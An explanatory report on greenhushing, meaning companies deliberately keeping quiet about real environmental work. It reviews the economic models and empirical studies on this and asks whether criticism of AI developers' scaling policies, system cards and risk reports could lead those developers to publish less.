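# Greenhushing, and whether criticizing AI developers that disclose makes them disclose less

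## What greenhushing is and what AI developers publish

Greenhushing is deliberately saying little or nothing in public about real environmental work or climate targets. The word plays on greenwashing, which means overstating what a company does for the environment. One common explanation for greenhushing is that companies fear criticism, because advertising a climate target invites journalists and campaigners to check it.

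AI developers face a similar choice. Several publish documents about the dangers of their models, including weaknesses they found in their own protections, and outsiders criticize those documents, sometimes harshly. If the criticism falls mainly on the developers that publish, others may conclude that it is safer to publish little. Whether this happens is an open question, and people who discuss the environmental version have confused it by using "greenhushing" to mean several different things.

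### Where the word came from

The complaint that criticism makes companies say less about their environmental efforts is older than the word "greenhushing". In 2007 the Canadian firm TerraChoice checked the environmental claims on 1,018 products in large stores and concluded that all but one carried claims that were false or risked misleading buyers. Bob Langert, then a McDonald's vice president, answered on the company's blog that many companies say little about their environmental efforts because "they are concerned they will be met only with criticism", which he called "greenmuting". *Inside the “greenmuting” paradox*, by the sustainability writer Joel Makower, retells the exchange and mostly sides with Langert. Langert had a stake in the argument because he worked for the kind of big brand that, in Makower's view, activists would accuse of greenwashing whatever it did. Langert also listed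 other motives for silence, such as the belief that few customers care and the worry that talk creates pressure for expensive action.

The term "greenhushing" was in use by 2008, when C. Martens put it in the title of an article on a Danish communications website. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016; in print 2017) later gave it an academic definition. The study examined 31 small places to stay in the Peak District, a national park in England. All 31 held an environmental certificate, which they had obtained by describing their practices to auditors, who then visited to verify them. The researchers took 1,389 statements from these audits and looked for the same practices on the businesses' websites. They found 407 of them, or about 30%. Only one website mentioned climate change.

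From outside, companies that do good work and keep quiet look the same as companies with nothing to report. Font and colleagues call the first kind "silent green firms" and the second "silent brown firms". Telling them apart takes an independent record of what each company does, and the audits provide one, which lets the study identify greenhushing. The University of Bath's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* reports a later survey of 300 UK hotels, which found that 62% of hotel websites carried no sustainability information. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the hotels had anything to publicize.

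In eight interviews, the Peak District owners explained their silence mostly by talking about their guests, who had come on holiday to enjoy themselves and might suspect that a "green" cottage would be less comfortable. Font and colleagues also argue that silence protects a business from cynical customers who would see its statements as hypocrisy, which is closer to the fear of criticism that Langert described. But the owners hardly mentioned campaigners or journalists, so the founding study documents the silence very well but gives only weak support to the idea that critics cause it.

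South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy that also develops carbon offsets, popularized the word "greenhushing." One of its directors later told the environmental news site Grist that the firm had "definitely" brought the term into the mainstream. In its press release *Going green, then going dark* (2022), South Pole reported that about one in four of the companies it surveyed had set emissions targets in line with climate science but did not plan to publicize them. A target listed on a public register could still count as unpublicized if the company did not promote it. South Pole suggested that press scrutiny, criticism from campaign groups and the threat of lawsuits "may be deterring" companies from being open.

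### Three uses of one word

Greenhushing, in the strict sense used in the Peak District study, is when a company chooses not to publicize a real achievement or target. The term now also covers two other kinds of behaviour.

Sometimes a company says less because it has withdrawn a claim it could not support. The NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses corporate climate plans, looked for greenhushing in its analyses of more than 70 companies and reported no sign of it. It did find companies such as Nestlé, Nike and Volvo Group stepping back from claims of carbon neutrality that had relied on buying offsets. Danone stopped calling brands like Evian carbon neutral and at the same time pledged to cut methane emissions from its fresh milk by 30% by 2030. NewClimate counts this as an improvement, which seems right. Yet a Trellis article on 2025 as "the year of greenhushing" includes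 the meat companies Tyson and JBS, which settled complaints by agreeing to tone down or drop their "net zero" claims. If greenhushing includes dropping a doubtful claim, then some greenhushing is what critics of greenwashing want.

Companies can also drop or weaken the target itself. Grist reported that BP and Amazon had scaled back some of their climate targets. It treated this as a separate trend from silence, which seems right. The Independent was less careful when it covered the South Pole survey under the headline *One in four companies quietly shelving progress on net-zero pledges*. The companies had not shelved their progress, and three-quarters of those surveyed had raised their net-zero budgets since the previous December.

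Definitions also differ on motive. MIT Sloan's *What is greenhushing?* defines the word as downplaying sustainability goals "to avoid public comment and uninformed scrutiny". Calling a company a greenhusher in this sense assumes that scrutiny caused its silence and that the scrutiny was uninformed. The definition that Font and colleagues use requires only that the withholding be deliberate, which suits this report better because the cause is in dispute. There can also be several causes at once. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* reports that Australian firms with carbon-neutral certificates keep quiet partly to avoid accusations of greenwashing and partly because few customers ask.

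All three uses have counterparts in AI. A developer might keep a safety test result to itself, delete a statement about its safeguards because the statement was wrong, or abandon a commitment. Only the unpublished test result resembles greenhushing in the strict sense, and the comparison is imperfect. The guesthouse owner withholds good news, whereas an AI developer's test results usually combine good news (the developer looked for the danger and built protections) with bad news (the danger was there). A developer that publishes only the favourable facts is practising selective disclosure, which is closer to greenwashing. The broader term "going quiet" covers any case in which a developer publishes less than it otherwise would, whether it publishes nothing, publishes later, or publishes a document that is vaguer or has fewer findings.

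### The documents

Here, "safety document" means a scaling policy, system card or risk report that an AI developer writes and publishes about itself.

A scaling policy sets out the safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. All twelve describe protections for models in public use, but only eight name conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Most of these policies were voluntary at first, although a California law now requires large developers to publish one.

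Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, is one example. Much of it is a table covering four kinds of danger, from chemical and biological weapons to AI systems that could automate AI research. For each, the table gives the level of ability that would call for stronger protection, Anthropic's own plans, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For that threshold, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, control who is exempt from them, and pay outsiders who find ways around them. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It declines to promise the industry-wide measures on its own, arguing that if careful developers stopped while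 others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Rival companies are among the readers of a scaling policy. Anthropic says the first version of its policy, from September 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, though this is the company's own account of its influence. After version 3.0 came out in February 2026, other readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic rewrote both in version 3.1 about five weeks later. In this small case, outside comments made the document more precise.

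A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. In its early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. Such an admission is useful to researchers, but it is also easy to hold against the company. Competitors read system cards too. Anthropic has cited OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as evidence that other companies had built filters against bioweapon requests similar to its own.

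A risk report assesses the risks from a developer's models together and how well its safeguards address them, while a system card covers the model it accompanies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, describes this overall risk assessment as what risk reports add to existing system cards. Anthropic published its first report under the new policy in February 2026 and its second on August 14. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the personal blog rud.is, the second report is 186 pages long and raises two of four risk ratings, neither to above "low". One of them rose after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

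Few members of the public will read a 186-page report, so bloggers and reporters decide much of what everyone else learns from it. Anthropic aims to submit its risk reports to outside reviewers, who are their closest official readers. The public version has redactions on subjects such as training methods and partner organizations. Anthropic also cuts passages from the public copy of its roadmap of safety goals, partly to keep attackers from learning about its current protections, while staff and the board see the full text. Some information is therefore withheld for security reasons, so a redaction is not necessarily a response to criticism.

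### The critics

Safety researchers and campaigners mostly want developers to do more, or to keep to what they said they would do. They read policies closely and remember earlier versions. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused it of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's analysts called their first reaction "rather negative" and noted that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they also reported that it was not lowering any existing protection. A company that had never made these promises could not be accused of breaking them. The hypocrisy penalty is the extra blame people receive when their conduct contradicts their own claims, compared with people who made no claim.

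The press reaches far more people and has far less room to explain findings. The Independent's headline on climate targets shows how even a fairly simple finding can change by the time it reaches general readers. Coverage of a statement that a risk has gone from "very low" to "low" could easily mention the increase and omit that the risk is still low.

Other critics, including some politicians and investors, object to AI developers publishing risk findings at all. They see a published finding that a model might help someone build a weapon as fear-mongering, and they may suspect the developer of seeking attention or inviting regulation. Environmental disclosure has had similar critics. MIT Sloan describes companies caught between activists who accuse them of greenwashing and officials in states such as Florida and West Virginia who condemn sustainable investing altogether. A developer can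 answer a researcher who complains of a missing test by running the test and publishing the result, but it can satisfy people who object to publishing risk findings only by publishing fewer of them.

### The claim in four links

The case for silence fits in a sentence. As Trellis' *Greenhushing* puts it for environmental claims, nobody can criticize a company, let alone sue it, over something it never said. To get from there to the conclusion that criticizing AI developers makes them publish less, four things have to be true:

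1. Publishing a safety document draws criticism.
2. It draws more criticism than publishing nothing would.
3. The criticism costs the developer something it cares about, such as customers, recruits, investors or the goodwill of regulators.
4. The developer then publishes less than it would have done.

Each link can fail independently. A system card may draw no criticism because few people read it or because its readers approve. Critics may also target developers that don't publish. A scorecard, meaning a published rating of several developers against the same list of items, can give a developer that publishes nothing a zero on every item. Publishing nothing then does a developer more harm than publishing, even if every published document gets a bad review.

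Even frequent criticism can be easy to ignore. A developer may lose an argument among specialists without losing any customers, and if its staff and investors take no notice either, it has little reason to change what it publishes.

The last link is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing what a developer published with what it would have published otherwise. A criticized developer might correct the document or add the evidence that critics said was missing. It might also publish less for unrelated reasons, such as a rushed release or a wish to keep methods from competitors. A less detailed system card after a month of bad press could therefore support the claim or have one of these other explanations.

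## How to work out when criticism makes silence pay

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents a mathematical model of a company deciding how much environmental news to publish while an activist watches. In the model, pressure from the activist reduces greenwashing but leads some companies to disclose less, and the model can be used to identify which ones.

### A company with good and bad news

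At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, campaigners held a mock awards ceremony and gave BP the prize for best greenwash, because its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising left out its large oil exploration business. Exxon had spent years casting doubt on climate change, yet it attracted less attention from activists. Lyon and Maxwell's model assumes that activists behave this way and works out how a company would respond.

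The company has two activities that affect the environment. Each either succeeds, adding u to the company's value, or fails, adding a smaller amount d. Investors know the chance of success, r, so r measures how well everyone expects the company to perform. The manager learns each result with probability θ (theta). Investors know θ, but they can't see whether he has learned a particular result. He can withhold results but can't lie, because outsiders can verify whatever he publishes. He wants to keep the share price as high as possible until all the results come out.

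A manager who knows only of successes publishes them, and one who knows only of failures says nothing. The choice is harder for a manager who knows of one success and one failure. He can publish both (full disclosure), publish neither (silence), or publish only the success. Lyon and Maxwell call the last option partial disclosure, and it is their definition of greenwashing. This report calls it selective disclosure. One of Lyon and Maxwell's examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when it had installed the system on 3 of its 26 ships.

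When the company publishes one success and nothing about the other activity, the activist investigates. With probability α (alpha) he proves that the company hid a failure and inflicts a cost P, for instance by starting a boycott. The expected penalty is therefore α × P. The most a company could ever gain by hiding a failure is u − d, so Lyon and Maxwell measure pressure by comparing the two:

η = αP / (u − d)

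There is no pressure when η (eta) is 0, and when η reaches 1 the expected penalty cancels out even the largest possible gain from hiding a failure.

The activist never punishes silence, and he never punishes a company for admitting a failure. He only punishes hiding a failure behind a success.

### Which companies go quiet

Without pressure, a manager with mixed results always publishes the success and hides the failure. Under pressure, the choice depends on what investors already expect. A company with a poor outlook publishes both, because it gains a lot by proving the success and loses little by admitting a failure that investors expected. A company with an excellent outlook publishes neither, because investors already assumed the success and admitting the failure would do it a lot of harm. Companies in between gain the most from publishing only the success, and they keep doing so until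 the penalty gets too large.

The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to a manager with mixed results who had an even chance of learning each result. The percentages are values of r, the company's chance of success.

| Expected penalty | Publishes both results | Publishes only the success | Publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Always | Never |
| A quarter of the largest possible gain | Below 25% | 40% to 86% | Above about 94% |
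| The largest possible gain or more | Below 67% | Never | Above 67% |

In the gaps in the middle row, the company's best strategy is to choose at random between the two neighbouring options. Going from the middle row to the bottom row eliminates greenwashing, but it also makes every company with a chance of success between 67% and 86% publish nothing instead of one true piece of good news.

Some invented figures show why the strong company prefers silence. Suppose a success is worth 10, a failure is worth 0, and the expected penalty is 10. The manager again has an even chance of learning each result, and he knows of one success and one failure. Publishing both makes any company worth 10. If the company's chance of success is 80%, investors who hear nothing value it at about 12.7, because they think it may have no results yet and they expect good ones. If its chance of success is 30%, they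 value it at only about 3.5 when it is silent. Publishing only the success is worth 8 to the strong company and 3 to the weak one after the penalty. The strong company therefore publishes nothing, and the weak one publishes both results.

Lyon and Maxwell call the companies that go quiet "uninformed greens" and the ones that open up "informed browns". Under heavy pressure, a company goes quiet if its chance of success, r, is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that its manager knows his own results. If the manager learns half of his results, the threshold is 67%, so a company with an 80% chance of success keeps quiet. If he learns nine in ten, the threshold rises to 91% and the same company publishes everything, because investors who know that a manager is well informed don't believe that he has nothing to report.

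For this reason Lyon and Maxwell favour policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, formal procedures that include measuring a company's environmental effects. Companies in the model have no reason to adopt one themselves, because it takes away their excuse for silence. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study by Magali Delmas which found that many American companies declined a standard system of this kind because they wanted to limit public access to their internal information. Similarly, if outsiders know that an AI developer runs a particular safety test on every model, a system card without the result would look suspicious.

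### Why better companies don't always disclose more

In the model, disclosure doesn't rise steadily with performance. A better company more often has purely good results, which it publishes, but it is also more likely to publish nothing when its results are mixed. Under heavy pressure, with a manager who learns half of his results, a company with a 60% chance of success publishes 0.72 results on average. At 70% the average falls to about 0.60, because the company now publishes nothing when its results are mixed. At 90% it is back up to about 0.86.

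This means an outsider can't rank companies by how much they publish. Lyon and Maxwell also use it to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some found that companies with worse toxic emissions published more about the environment, and another found that cleaner companies did.

Their evidence is stronger for one half of their prediction, that companies expected to perform poorly disclose more under pressure. Erin Reid and Michael Toffel found that shareholder resolutions did more to make companies disclose their climate strategies in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, than elsewhere. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Neither finding shows a company with a good record going quiet, which is the half of the prediction that bears on greenhushing and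 that the management researchers Carlos and Lewis later tested.

A 2005 version of the paper also considered laws that require disclosure. In the model, a law has an advantage over the activist because it can also punish silence. The paper concluded that such laws could do better than activists' audits, but that the penalties needed might be too large to be politically acceptable. In that case, it recommended combining disclosure rules, activist audits and environmental management systems.

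In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist never attacks a company that publishes its failures, but some critics of AI developers object to publishing risk findings at all. A developer facing such critics can be attacked even for full disclosure, so silence is more attractive than the model suggests.

### Why silence can count against a company

Two papers from 1981 give a reason to expect companies to publish everything even without activists. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can write any true statement on the label, such as "at least three apples".

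If the label is blank, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. Buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller's best choice is to state the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyer again.

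*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer treats any missing fact as bad news, so the salesman hides nothing. If the public judged AI developers this way, a developer that published no system card would look worse than one that admitted serious weaknesses in its system card.

The argument depends on two conditions that often fail. The first is that disclosure is free. Suppose that, in the apple box example, every number of apples is equally likely, buyers pay $1 for each apple they expect, and labelling a box costs the seller $5. Sellers with fewer than about 10 apples then leave the label blank, and buyers pay about $5 for a blank box. If labelling costs $30, sellers with fewer than about 60 apples leave the label blank, and buyers pay about $30 for a blank box.

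Criticism that falls only on companies that publish works like the cost of the label, which would stop everyone from labelling if it were $50. As the criticism becomes more damaging, better companies also stop publishing. Buyers can then infer less from any one company's silence, so they have less reason to punish it.

The second condition is that the audience knows the seller has something to report. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted his apples. Milgrom notes that his own model goes further and in effect lets the buyer check the claim "I have reported everything I know". Real audiences can rarely check that claim. If an AI developer publishes no result for a biological weapons test, outsiders may not know whether it found a danger, found none, or never ran the test. This uncertainty lets strong companies keep quiet in Lyon and Maxwell's model, and it is why Font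 and colleagues needed audit records to tell silent green firms from silent brown ones.

Limited attention also weakens the argument. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he heard. Even this sceptical buyer gets a selective account. People who know a long risk report only from news stories are in a similar position.

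### Why people punish hypocrites

Lyon and Maxwell assume that activists are harsher on companies that claim virtue, and support this with cases such as BP's. They also cite interviews by John Peloza, in which many managers worried that promoting their good works would look self-serving. Neither source shows that people blame hypocrites more than others who behave just as badly.

In experiments published as *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues studied how people judge individuals. Participants took someone's condemnation of bad behaviour as a sign that the person behaved well, and found this more convincing than the person saying so directly. When the person turned out to do what they had condemned, participants judged them more harshly than someone who had lied about behaving well.

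The researchers then tested whether people object to the contradiction itself or to being misled. Some hypocrites condemned a behaviour while admitting that they did it themselves. Participants didn't judge these "honest" hypocrites negatively, but they were less lenient toward hypocrites who admitted to an unrelated fault instead. People therefore seem to penalise hypocrites mainly for giving a false impression.

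If this carries over to companies, a developer should lose less by reporting that it has fallen short of its own scaling policy than by letting a journalist find out. It may not carry over, because a company has customers, competitors and a legal department, and its critics have reasons to attack it that a participant judging a stranger doesn't have. The experiments also didn't cover promises that people had relied on. Anthropic published its rewritten scaling policy openly, and critics still accused it of breaking promises.

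### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They describe a developer choosing between a detailed system card, a thin one and none at all. The detailed card brings it 10 units of benefit, such as trust from customers and regulators. The thin card brings 6 and silence brings 0. Critics attack the detailed card with a chance of 0.8, the thin card with a chance of 0.4 and silence with a chance of 0.1. Each criticism costs the developer s units, so the choices are worth:

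- detailed card: 10 − 0.8s
- thin card: 6 − 0.4s
- silence: −0.1s

| Cost of a criticism (s) | Detailed card | Thin card | Silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | −0.5 | Detailed card |
| 15 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | Thin card |
| 25 | −10 | −4 | −2.5 | Silence |

The developer does best with the detailed card when s is below 10, the thin card when it is between 10 and 20, and silence when it is above 20. As criticism becomes more damaging, the developer cuts detail before it stops publishing. A count of published system cards would not show the loss of detail.

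Now suppose that critics attack all three choices with the same chance, 0.8. The detailed card is worth 10 − 0.8s, the thin card 6 − 0.8s and silence −0.8s. The detailed card is best however large s is, because the developer pays the same for criticism whatever it does. What drives the developer to silence is the difference between the criticism it gets for publishing and the criticism it gets for saying nothing. Harshness matters only because it multiplies that difference. In the first version, the detailed card beats silence as long as

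(0.8 − 0.1) × s < 10

which means as long as s is below about 14.

Critics can change the result without becoming gentler. Suppose they criticize silence with probability 0.4 and treat the two cards as before. Silence is then never the best choice, because the thin card draws no more criticism than silence and still brings in 6 units. But the developer prefers the thin card to the detailed one when s is above 10, so critics who want detail also have to make thin documents less attractive.

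If critics start attacking thin cards as often as detailed ones and mostly ignore silence, publishing a thin card is never the developer's best choice. The detailed card then stays best until s reaches about 14 instead of 10, but above that the developer publishes nothing, whereas before it would have published a thin card until s reached 20. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much criticism already hurts the developer.

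If customers and regulators treat a missing system card as bad news, as buyers would in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, a silent developer takes a loss even before any criticism is counted. With a loss of 4 units and the original chances of criticism, silence is the best choice only when s is above about 33.

The example also assumes that every criticism does the same harm. The findings on honest hypocrites suggest that a weakness the developer reports itself might harm it less than one somebody else uncovers. If each criticism of the detailed card did half as much harm, that card would be worth 10 − 0.4s. It would then always be worth more than the thin card, and more than silence until s reached about 33.

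## Whether companies that were challenged publicized less

Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that well-regarded companies will go quiet under pressure, but they had no example of a company with a good record doing so. In *Strategic Silence* (2017), Carlos and Lewis looked for examples among the winners of an environmental honour, asking whether a public challenge made a winner stop mentioning the honour.

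### An honour that some winners stopped mentioning

The honour was a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which started in 1999 and selects the top 10% of companies in a range of industries. Membership is public, so the researchers could tell silent green firms from silent brown ones without the audit records that the Peak District study needed.

Carlos and Lewis followed 276 American members of the index between 1999 and 2014, for an average of between five and six years each. For each year, they recorded whether the company publicized its membership, which gave them 1,486 observations. Appearing on the index's own list didn't count, since every company in the sample did that.

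They used two separate measures of challenges. One was shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The other was the number of articles about protests, boycotts and lawsuits against the company. Counting articles gives more weight to challenges that get more coverage, which makes sense if companies worry about how they look.

Carlos and Lewis expected companies to publicize an award less when they faced an accusation that contradicted what the award implied. A company that boasts of an environmental award while campaigners accuse it of polluting a river looks hypocritical, but the award doesn't conflict with complaints about executive pay. Carlos and Lewis also expected the effect to be stronger at companies already known for their environmental record, where the contradiction would be more glaring.

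The study estimated the effect with a probit model, a standard method for working out how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with circumstances. It also corrected for self-selection, because companies partly choose whether to pursue a place in the index, and those that do may be keener on publicity than those that don't. Such a correction usually starts by estimating how likely each company was to be in the index, then uses that estimate in the main calculation.

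Challenges made companies with strong environmental reputations less likely to publicize their membership, relative to companies with weak reputations, which publicized more when challenged. The effect of a shareholder resolution on the chance of publicizing differed by 12.5 percentage points between the two groups, and the effect of each article about a protest, boycott or lawsuit differed by 3.6 points.

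The 12.5 points are the difference between how a resolution changed the chance of publicizing at a well-regarded company and at a company with a weak reputation. In a hypothetical case, a resolution might raise the chance by 5 points at the company with the weak reputation and lower it by 7.5 points at the well-regarded one, a difference of 12.5 points. The drop at the well-regarded company can therefore be much smaller than 12.5 points. The 3.6 points for each article are also a difference between two responses, but they add up across articles. Five articles would widen the gap by roughly 18 points if the effect stayed constant, which is only approximately true in a probit model.

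For a company with a weak reputation, an award from an independent index is a useful reply to an accusation, because nobody expected much of the company. This is close to Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that companies with a poor outlook disclose more under pressure. Criticism may therefore lead companies with weak reputations to publicize their good works more, and companies with strong reputations to publicize theirs less.

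Meanwhile, the share of index members that publicized their membership rose from 15% to nearly 80% over the period, so criticism didn't silence companies in general. Most were becoming more willing to mention the honour, while the well-regarded ones that had just been in trouble lagged behind. The gap also depended on the audience. Carlos and Lewis found that the fear of looking hypocritical was stronger when people understood and valued the index, so an award becomes riskier to mention as it becomes more respected.

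The research reached a wider audience through a press summary from the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, an academic network to which both researchers belong. The summary describes 18 years of data on thousands of companies, while the paper covers 16 years and 276 companies. The summary also reports that companies became less likely to publicize their membership when activists targeted them. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that this was true of all targeted companies, but the paper contradicts that for companies with weak reputations.

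The summary gives the example of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which joined the index in 2002 and promoted its membership for several years. In early 2006 an environmental group, the Save Our Springs Alliance, sued AMD over a plan to build a corporate campus in a sensitive watershed near Austin, Texas. AMD then said nothing about the index for two years, although it remained a member through at least 2014.

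Since AMD kept its place in the index, it was withholding something true, which is greenhushing in the strict sense. Its reason is less clear. The timing fits Carlos and Lewis's explanation, because a company accused of endangering a watershed would look hypocritical advertising an environmental award. But companies being sued also tend to say less about the subject of the lawsuit on their lawyers' advice, even when they don't risk looking hypocritical.

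The same doubt applies to the study as a whole. Activists don't pick their targets at random, and a company that attracts a boycott may be changing in other ways that make its publicists cautious. The correction for self-selection accounts for how companies came to be in the index, but not for how activists chose among them. Still, the pattern of results supports Carlos and Lewis's reading. If challenged companies were just distracted or short of money, one would expect those with weak reputations to go quiet too, but they publicized more.

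Ben Lewis thinks the silence does harm because companies copy prominent competitors. He told the Alliance that sustainable practices "really take off" when a company like Walmart adopts them. He suggested that campaigners might achieve more by working with industry leaders than by stoking outrage that makes them go silent. The study didn't test this advice, since it measured publicity and did not track challenged companies' environmental practices or whether their competitors noticed.

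### A larger study that infers silence from a curve

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, a 2026 working paper, covers more companies and more years, with 1,512 companies from the STOXX Global 1800, an index of large listed companies around the world, from 2003 to 2022. The researchers gave each company two yearly scores between 0 and 1, following a method that Hawn and Ioannou published in 2016. The disclosure score comes from 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reports on its initiatives to cut greenhouse gases. The internal score comes from 21 questions about what the company does, such as whether it has a social responsibility committee or sets environmental criteria for choosing suppliers.

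The researchers reasoned that if companies greenhush, disclosure should rise with internal effort up to a point and then fall, because the companies doing the most would start to hide some of their work. They report finding this curve, and that it turns down earlier for companies with better reputations. They conclude that threats to reputation are a main cause of greenhushing.

In the paper's explanation, investors can't see how well a company manages its environmental affairs, so they guess from the number of green initiatives it has. The more a company publishes, the more likely outsiders are to check it. A well-run company usually passes, but critics sometimes find fault with it anyway. Suppose a well-run company passes 80% of the time, a badly run one passes 40% of the time, and investors put the chance that a company is well run at 35%. Under the paper's formulas, a check would raise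 investors' estimate for a well-run company to about 45% on average. If they already put the chance at 90%, the check would raise it only to about 91%. Publishing also has a cost, so a company that investors already trust publishes less.

The researchers describe this company as afraid that scrutiny will do it more harm than good. Their formulas don't support such a strong reading. In the model, a well-run company always gains on average from a check, however much investors already trust it, and unfair critics shrink the gain but don't turn it into a loss. The company falls silent because investors already trust it enough that a check would gain it little, which could happen even without hostile critics.

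A more serious problem is that the data don't directly show any company withholding information. The 24 disclosure questions don't cover whether a company publicized the 21 internal practices. A company could publish its safety policy, its supplier criteria and the names of its committee members and still score low on disclosure, because some of the questions concern other things, such as whether it has endorsed the UN Global Compact or the OECD's guidelines. The scores also come from ASSET4, a commercial database that draws largely on what companies make public. A practice that a company kept secret would probably be missing from its internal score as well, so the companies that greenhush most thoroughly would be the hardest to identify in the data.

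The downturn depends on how the researchers calculate it. In one test they sorted companies into ten bands by internal score and compared each band's disclosure with the lowest band's. The table converts some of their results into the number of extra items, out of 24, that companies in a band disclosed.

| Band for internal practices | Extra items, not allowing for last year's disclosure | Extra items, allowing for last year's disclosure |
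|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 (highest) | 10.4 | 0.7 |

Companies that did more also disclosed more, across all ten bands, when the researchers didn't control for last year's disclosure. The downturn appears only when they do control for it, and then disclosure is roughly flat from the third band to the ninth and dips in the tenth. With that control, the comparison is of how much companies disclose given what they disclosed a year earlier. A company that already answers yes to most of the 24 questions has little left to add, and that alone could produce a dip of this size in the top band.

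The researchers also fitted a smooth curve that rises and then falls. In the simplest version, it peaks at an internal score of 0.80, but three-quarters of the observations are at 0.58 or below. From the peak to the highest possible score, the curve falls by less than one item out of 24. A curve with a built-in bend also tends to turn down somewhere even when the true relationship only levels off, as it does in the middle column of the table.

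The paper defines reputation as freedom from public controversies. A company with none in a given year scores 100, and more than half of the observations have that score. Companies with a perfect score disclosed about 2.6 percentage points less than those at the bottom of the scale, or under two-thirds of one item. The researchers read this as well-regarded companies protecting their good names. But it also means that companies with more controversies disclosed slightly more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that criticism makes companies disclose less. When the researchers compared each company with itself in other years, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to how little the controversy score changes from year to year. They may be right, but the data still don't show companies disclosing less after a controversy.

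The paper is weak evidence that the greenest companies hold back from publicizing their record, and much weaker evidence that critics are the reason. Carlos and Lewis had a far smaller sample, but they could observe companies' silence directly because they knew that each company had the honour and whether it had mentioned it.

### Companies that disclosed more under scrutiny

Three other studies looked at information that companies hand over about their environmental effects, and they give critics a better report.

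Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, looked for selective disclosure in the figures that 4,750 listed companies, headquartered in 45 countries, published on their environmental effects from 2004 to 2007. They found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger international expectations of openness.

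*When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), an earlier version of the work with slightly different data, distinguishes companies that are famous in general from those that are conspicuous on a particular subject. Walmart is famous and, because it employs so many people, also conspicuous on labour relations. Nike has far fewer employees but attracts attention over conditions at its suppliers' factories. On the environment, a company becomes conspicuous by doing a lot of damage. These conspicuous companies were less selective in what they disclosed, and general fame had the same effect only where campaigners and citizens could watch companies.

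Marquis and Toffel measured how closely people could watch a company by features of the country where it had its headquarters, including how well citizens were connected to ideas from abroad, whether the law protected activism, and whether environmental organizations were there to organize it. Carlos and Lewis instead measured attacks on particular companies. Marquis and Toffel's results therefore concern the standing threat of being caught, which a company can respond to before anyone accuses it of anything.

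As in Lyon and Maxwell's model, selective disclosure can fall because companies add the bad figures or because they withdraw the good ones. A mass withdrawal is unlikely, though, because sustainability reporting was becoming more common. Fewer than half of the world's 250 largest companies issued sustainability reports in 2004, and more than 80% did by 2008. Marquis and Toffel also cite a 1994 study by Abrahamson and Park, which found that companies avoided disclosing bad financial news unless their boards and investors were actively monitoring them.

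Shareholder resolutions allow the most direct comparison with Carlos and Lewis, who also counted them. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, examined whether large American companies answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, a questionnaire that asks companies on behalf of investors about their emissions and climate strategies. A company was more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed an environmental resolution against it or against another company in its industry. Reid and Toffel found a similar pattern for threats of regulation.

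The spillover counts against a simple version of the greenhushing story, in which criticism of one company teaches its competitors that it is safer to say little. After a resolution against one oil company, the others became more willing to answer questions. They seem to have learned that investors had started to ask, and that a good reply could spare them a resolution of their own.

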